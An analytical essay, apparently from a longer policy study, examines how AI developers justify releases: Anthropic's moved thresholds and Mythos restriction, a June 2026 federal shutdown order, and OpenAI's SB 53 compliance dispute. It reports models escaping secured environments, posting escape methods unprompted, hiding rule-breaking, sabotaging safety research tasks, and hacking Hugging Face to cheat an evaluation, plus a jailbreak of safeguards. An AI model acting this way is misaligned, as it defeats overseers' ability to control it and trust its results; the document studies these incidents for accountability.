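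The redacted incident is harder to assess. Anthropic said that it had removed something, and Claude said that it was important, but readers can't tell whether it would change the rating. METR's four tests suit this problem, and a reviewer could apply them without revealing what happened. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review, but it had not done so for this report. Anthropic has since given some METR staff much broader access inside the company.

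### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic rewrote two of its capability thresholds between the February and August reports. Critics suspect that companies change such thresholds when a new model is about to cross them.

| Threshold | Wording in February | Current wording | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model can "significantly help" a capable group cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and the damage could match or exceed that of COVID-19 | To follow the threat more closely |
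| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of progress into one | A model could replace all the research staff at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely | To identify the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The new weapons threshold is stricter in one respect, since it covers less destructive weapons than before, but it requires a model to give much more help. Anthropic made this change on 26 May, shortly before it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. In August it reported that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold.

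Crossing the old threshold would not have forced Anthropic to stop, because its policy no longer committed it to stopping unilaterally. But Anthropic would have had to discuss in its risk report whether it met its own recommendations for the industry at that level. Those recommendations would probably require enough security to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's protections against theft still did not cover attacks by nation states. Under the new wording, Anthropic did not have to make this awkward comparison.

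Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold. The median estimate in the February survey was that Claude Opus 4.6 had increased staff productivity by 100%, so half the staff surveyed would have placed the model at or above a threshold of doubled productivity. But the threshold's February wording referred to progress, so Anthropic's clarification is the more natural reading.

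Anthropic went further in the July revision, deciding that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by ten points a year, but new ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI tools would fall to five. Tools that bring it back up to ten would double progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the pace would be the same as before. Anthropic argued that the trend might just continue in this case, whereas the threshold should identify the point at which AI begins to improve itself at a dramatically increasing rate.

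This is a reasonable definition of that danger, but other rules depend on it. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold. Until then, Anthropic's commitments to delay and the requirement to commission an outside review of a heavily redacted report don't apply. A narrower threshold postpones both obligations, and Anthropic decides when a model has crossed it. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

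Mowshowitz expected any leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. But he also expected developers to respond to an obviously dangerous model that had not technically crossed a threshold. He thought companies should sometimes follow a rule even after they have come to consider it mistaken, because people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't count. He considered Anthropic's release decisions good so far, and the new research threshold acceptable. He was more concerned that the weapons threshold now covered only one way a model could help.

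Anthropic generally responds that the policy is a "living document" that it will revise as it learns more. It publishes each version and records the changes, which let critics compare the wording. It gave a full paragraph of reasons for the July change, but for the May change it gave one clause in the policy's changelog, saying that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". By the *State Farm* standard for policy changes, the July explanation is adequate and the May one is thin.

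The dates are suspicious but don't prove a pretext. Anthropic's testing may have shown that "significantly help" was too vague to apply, which would be a legitimate reason to change it just before a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every change to the policy, and the board must approve it. The papers for the May proposal might therefore show whether the two executives had already seen the new models' biology results, and whether anyone had told them the models would cross the old threshold.

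### Anthropic as the judge of its own benefits

In August, Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the drawbacks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the benefits it cited included its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, its support for safety laws, its alignment research and the information it publishes about risk. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was speeding up other developers, who learn from its research, use its models and attract investment because of its success.

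Mowshowitz thought the listed benefits had some merit but fell far short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic. Of the conclusion, he wrote, "They would think that." He could see arguments on both sides but did not believe the company could be objective about whether the world was better off with it in business. The people who approve the report run the company, and a negative answer would mean giving up most of what they had built.

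Anthropic's best reply is that it publishes the argument, including the effects that count against it, so that others can disagree. But METR's two reviews covered sabotage and automated research, not the benefits of keeping Anthropic at the frontier. An expert in testing AI models is not necessarily qualified to judge those benefits, which depend partly on whether competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices and whether its advice has improved any laws.

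Readers also can't tell from the two reports what would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and corrected an earlier one, yet reached the same conclusion as in February. It may have been right both times, since large benefits could outweigh a low risk as well as a very low one. But Anthropic did not say how much risk the benefits could justify, or which benefits would have to disappear before it stopped deploying.

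## The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview and the federal order of June 2026

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company keeps releasing models, but on 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model until then, and declined to put it on general sale. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to everyone, and three days after that the US government forced it to withdraw that model. Anthropic gave public reasons for both of its decisions, but the government has explained very little about its own.

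### Anthropic's reasons for holding the model back

Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, the first it had issued for a model without general release. In the abstract, Anthropic attributes the restriction to the model's "large increase in capabilities". In the introduction, it attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders fix software or help attackers break into it.

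The rest of the card supports the narrower reason. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. In a footnote, it added that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Hacking is not among the four risks Anthropic assesses under the policy, so the company made this decision outside it. No published rule determined when the restriction should begin or end.

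In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave models a set of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, but Mythos Preview did it reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two bugs. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported an improvement over earlier models, mainly in simulated attacks with many steps.

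The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The review missed some serious problems. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message. The model did so and, without being asked, also posted details of its method on public websites. In rare cases, early versions also broke rules and tried to hide it. Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally.

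Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed that staff were using Mythos Preview heavily. Anthropic could, without contradiction, trust its own employees with a model while withholding it from strangers who might misuse it. But the stated reason for the restriction was about misuse, and it gave readers no reason to expect that the company's first problems with the model would occur during internal use.

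### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

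The programme was meant to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted all users to have models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview without such blocks because they needed it to write attacks to test their defences.

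An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company published its analysis of the model's risks later than its own policy required. Anthropic published the analysis on 7 April and said that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether this breached the policy depends on whether a trial with chosen partners counted as public deployment.

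In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

### Publicity, computing capacity and copying

Many people doubted Anthropic's explanation. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* reports that some called the restriction hype to attract investment. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much humans had helped it. Anthropic did have a reason to impress investors, since it filed its draft prospectus less than two months later.

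In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had launched without causing a disaster. Epoch replied that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

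The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, one of the world's most heavily checked code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this work were probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws mattered.

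Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that with wide access, companies would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. This supports the restriction better than it supports Glasswing. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at producing them. Glasswing's partners were mainly looking for flaws, and earlier models could already find those well.

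The publicity explanation is therefore wrong if it means that Anthropic invented the danger. It may still be partly right, because a company can benefit from the attention that a true and alarming claim brings, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-2.

Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve the model to everyone. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors this. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those investors, so it had an interest in describing its rival as short of capacity. The high price gives the theory some support, since it suggests that the model was expensive to run. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists a later public model, Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. If models of this class had become cheaper to run, that could help explain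 why Anthropic could offer one to everyone.

But a shortage of computers doesn't explain the terms of access. If Anthropic had only been short of computers, it could have sold the model to the highest bidders for any purpose, or limited how much each customer used. Instead, it restricted its partners to cybersecurity work and gave away up to $100 million of usage. A shortage may still have made caution easier, because Anthropic would have given up fewer sales by waiting.

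A third commercial motive is the fear of copying. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* observes that once a leading developer releases a model, makers of free models distil it by training their own models on its outputs. Restricting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations would have slowed this. The motive can't have been very strong, though, since Anthropic exposed a similar model to the same risk nine weeks later.

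No internal document made public so far shows which of these explanations is right. Anthropic's forecasts of computing capacity from March would help, as would any message from before 7 April about how long to wait. The most useful evidence would show whether executives had considered a general release and rejected it because of the hacking tests, or had never thought one was possible.

### The general release of Fable 5

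On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. They were the same model with different safeguards, and it was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. Epoch cites a test of complete attacks in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

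The danger had not decreased, so Anthropic needed another reason to change course. It cited Fable's safeguards, which sent some risky requests to a weaker model. This is consistent with the Glasswing announcement, in which Anthropic had made better safeguards the condition for a wider release. An observer applying the *Chenery* rule would accept the reason because Anthropic had stated it two months before needing it.

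Two other versions of the April reason fit the June release less well. One, implied by the abstract, is that the "large increase in capabilities" in general was the problem, but then a slightly more capable model should also have stayed restricted. The other is that too many software flaws were still unfixed. WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, reported that by 22 May developers had fixed only 97 (about 6%) of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and that Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for not yet releasing the model. Fable 5 came out 18 days later, when most of the flaws were probably still open, so the release made sense only if the safeguards could stop attackers from using Fable to exploit those flaws.

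*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods. Others required very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use. The analysis also compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

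The results may still be correct, and the researchers found similar practices across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. But someone who doubted the size of the leap in April could not check it in June by repeating Anthropic's tests, even though a version of the model was now on sale.

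Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test the model. The model and its safeguards were also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Anthropic reported these results, but the researchers said it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence justified. This is a difference in confidence between two parts of one public document. The headline may have been defensible, since a sevenfold increase can still leave a low rate, but someone who read only the headline would not have known that anything had got worse.

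### The order of 12 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers can choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026). The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so by midnight it had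 shut down both models for everyone.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against an AI model unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review raised the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer.

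The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reported that according to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific national security rationale. Agencies normally have to give reasons that a court can review, as Wilbur Ross did in the census case. The export control law of 2018, the most likely basis for the order, exempts most decisions made under it from that requirement.

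Outsiders therefore had to infer the reason from partial accounts, each of which implied a different condition for ending the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A critic writing for CEPA, a policy institute, blamed the order on a report that researchers had found a simple way around one of Fable 5's refusals, and argued that the technique was ordinary defensive work. The letter dealt only with foreign access.

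| Possible reason for the order | Where it comes from | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government's own systems were vulnerable | An unnamed official | The government secures its systems |
| Fable 5's safeguards had a gap | A critic's account | Anthropic closes the gap |
| Foreign nationals could use the models | The terms of the order | Anthropic screens its users |

The way the government lifted the order doesn't settle the question. After two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. Mythos 5 has looser safeguards than Fable 5, so letting it return first suggests that the department cared more about who was using the model than about what the model would refuse. But the unnamed official had expected the government's systems to be ready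 within a few weeks, and Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. What it had told or promised the department in the meantime is not public.

Transformer thought the government had wanted to block Fable for everyone, Americans included, and had used export controls because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. If so, foreign access was not the real reason for the order. The official's remark supports this reading, since a model that threatens government systems is also dangerous when Americans use it. The remark also makes the order a poor example of a pretext, because an official who wanted to conceal the purpose would be unlikely to have described it to a reporter. The department may instead not have realised, when it wrote the letter, that Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users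 from the rest.

Some critics suspected retaliation. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. Although the think tank is critical of the administration, the article accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two weeks later, the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. This is some evidence against retaliation as the whole explanation, though the government only asked OpenAI, whereas it had ordered Anthropic.

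Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* describes an open letter in which more than 100 experts objected to the order. They argued that models of this class were not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the ban took the best tools away from defenders. Epoch's review supports the first point, but Epoch also found a large advance in exploiting flaws. The experts' argument therefore would not have addressed an official's worry about attacks on government networks.

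### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

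To customers, this looked much like Anthropic's restriction in April, since both companies gave a powerful new model to selected partners first. But the reasons were nearly opposite: Anthropic said it was holding back because of its own findings, while OpenAI made clear that it would otherwise have gone ahead. OpenAI was unusually frank about why it delayed, but the government did not explain what worried it about GPT-5.6 or what had changed twelve days later. The public therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer, because officials found a problem and OpenAI fixed it, or only kept customers waiting two weeks, because officials found nothing.

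The executive order had called for a framework to govern such reviews. Officials said they had finished it on 1 August, but they did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. On 1 September the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to enforce the request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, noted that the administration had still not released the framework. It added that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

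Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing system in practice, though no single step created one, because the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. His best evidence is the reported approval of GPT-5.6, since a company that is free to release a model doesn't need approval. But no developer is publicly known to have refused a request, so it is unclear how the government would respond to a refusal. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as its contract to supply the Defense Department.

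There are good reasons to keep parts of these reviews secret. Companies would share less if competitors could read their submissions, and publishing a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The executive order therefore promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. These reasons don't apply to the list of participating companies or the legal basis for the reviews, and they apply only weakly to the general rules on which models are covered.

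The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers could do little to challenge a finding that the framework covers their model, because the record is classified and the order sets no clear standard. This gives a company a reason to present its model to officials as favourably as it can, or to exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's. It might equally be more candid with officials than with the public, since officials can test the model and investors will never read what it tells them. Earlier agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

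Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but also to require disclosure of any restriction and let courts review it. The disclosure could wait until developers had fixed the flaws involved. Anthropic did something similar in April with flaws it had discovered, when it published cryptographic hashes for the unpatched ones and promised to reveal the details after they were fixed.

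## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws on what developers must tell regulators

The US government has not published its framework for testing new models, but California and the European Union have published rules on what developers must disclose. Before these rules took effect, developers largely decided what to publish about a release, and outsiders could hold them only to their promises.

### Google's late model card

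Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, its usual name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the state of the art, including safety tests and the model's significant limitations. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

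A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had not appeared a week later. The spokesperson didn't say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part governments played in its assessments. Google published a short report later in April.

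Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Google said it had done the tests and was late only in publishing the report, but for several weeks customers had nothing to check that claim against. A late report is also weaker evidence of why a company released a model, because the people writing it already know how the launch went.

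### What SB 53 requires

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept breaking voluntary promises, lawmakers should write requirements the companies couldn't avoid. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable they are, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The law would therefore not cover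 OpenAI's statements about a flattering chatbot or Meta's about romantic ones.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, and reviews both when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The company itself chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, much as *State Farm* requires agencies to explain a change of policy.

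The developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would break this rule today if the law covered the model, though a company might argue that it had not yet "deployed" the model. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation, and Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version.

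The required contents do not include the developer's reasons for deploying the model, so a company can publish a complete and accurate report while keeping its actual reasons private.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments.

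Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions long after the release. METR made this kind of comparison, by invitation, for Anthropic's sabotage report.

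The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Larch's chief executive announces that its filter blocks every serious cyberattack, and believes this, but never asked to see the test results. Larch could still be liable, because the belief was unreasonable.

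Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which legislators had reduced from $10 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law doesn't protect contractors or people who talk to the press, so it would not have covered the employees who told reporters about OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o.

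### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. On one of them, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the company's "High" level of cybersecurity capability. Because it could not rule this out, it treated the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". Altman was more definite on X, where he called the model the first that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

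OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High for cybersecurity to have protection against theft, safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The last requirement concerns OpenAI's own computers, where a model that is good at hacking might break out of its restricted environment or disable the software that monitors it.

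OpenAI had worked for months on safeguards against misuse, but its system card discloses that Britain's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to find a technique that got around them. With up to 200 attempts per request, the technique worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it thought such techniques would be hard to discover and partly because it expected to catch people who used them. The ten-hour result weakens the first reason, though the institute's testers are more skilled than most attackers.

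The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by deploying GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's defence depends on another column of the same table, which describes the risks of a High model. There the company wrote that a model able to bypass its safeguards could compromise OpenAI's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained that it had meant to require the table's safeguards only for models with this autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary.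 It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The entry on misalignment safeguards has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it could make to show it is protected against a misaligned model. That suggests the company should have put its argument about autonomy in a safeguards report, for its Safety Advisory Group to examine, instead of using it as a reason to go without the safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, the column on risk presumably explains what the safeguards are for,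 and those safeguards would achieve less with a model that can't act alone for long.

### Whether the model could act alone

Even OpenAI's reading required that the model lack long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability on proxy evaluations, and that experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the result. OpenAI used proxies because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

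The other evidence in the card is mixed. An outside security company, Irregular, gave the model a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it solved none. But OpenAI thought its own network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and an American government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a major attack by itself.

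However, OpenAI used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it could not rule the danger out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. A company with weak tests can easily meet the second standard. A safety case would have required OpenAI to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

### From an interpretation to a public justification

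OpenAI disclosed in the card that it had begun monitoring models used inside the company five months earlier, but that the system checked their work only afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. It wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics read the framework correctly, the company had used the model internally without protections that it had promised and knew it didn't have.

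Five days after the release, the spokesperson gave Nolan a much simpler account, saying that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Those statements are accurate only if OpenAI's reading is correct. Someone who saw them without the note in the card would not have learned that the company's compliance depended on its interpretation of a rule it called ambiguous.

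By the *Chenery* standard, OpenAI's reading counts as a reason given at the time, because the company published it with the model and before the complaint. But outsiders don't know when anyone at the company first adopted it. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It may always have meant the table this way and noticed the ambiguity when a model first triggered the rule. Or someone may have found that the monitoring was inadequate and then looked for a reading that didn't require it. Drafts of the framework from before April 2025 could support the first explanation. The Safety Advisory Group's papers would show whether the reading came before or after the staff knew that the monitoring fell short.

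SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements, not failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI could therefore defend its public claims by showing that its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable, but a court would still have to decide what the framework required. If the note changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI might also have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

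California's attorney general has not said which reading is right. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so it cannot obtain the internal papers by suing, which is how the plaintiffs in the census case got theirs.

The complaint also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow in February. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes itself as the company's framework under the California law. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document describes tiers of hacking ability but doesn't tie any tier to specific safeguards for internal use.

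A complaint like the one in February would now be harder to bring, because OpenAI could reply that the state enforces only the newer and vaguer document. OpenAI also promises in the older one to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision", which SB 53 doesn't require. In the newer one, it commits to documenting a justification but doesn't say it will publish one. Making frameworks binding has the unfortunate effect of giving companies a reason to move their more demanding promises elsewhere. Misleading the public about those promises could still violate the ban on false statements.

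### The escape in July 2026

That summer, critics again accused OpenAI of misapplying its framework. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, and Calvin thought this showed "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical ability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

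On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could introduce stronger controls. Pausing some work is less than halting development, though OpenAI could argue that it had not confirmed the rating.

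OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, as SB 53 did not require it to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, but most of the law's definitions of such incidents require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

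Later that month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. It said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had warned the governor in 2025 that small companies often cannot absorb such costs. Kimura thought the rules might be both necessary and good for OpenAI's business, and there is no public evidence of whether safety or business mattered more to the company.

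### Europe and New York

A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a Model Report justifying why it considers the model's risks acceptable. SB 53 does not require this justification. OpenAI includes in its own justifications the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold, so the AI Office could check whether any of those conditions had arisen.

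The public may get only a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document prepared for the EU. A good reason for having two versions is that the company can tell regulators about weaknesses that would help attackers if published. But only the AI Office can compare the two, so outsiders can't tell whether a summary merely shortens the company's argument or leaves out a fact that would change their minds.

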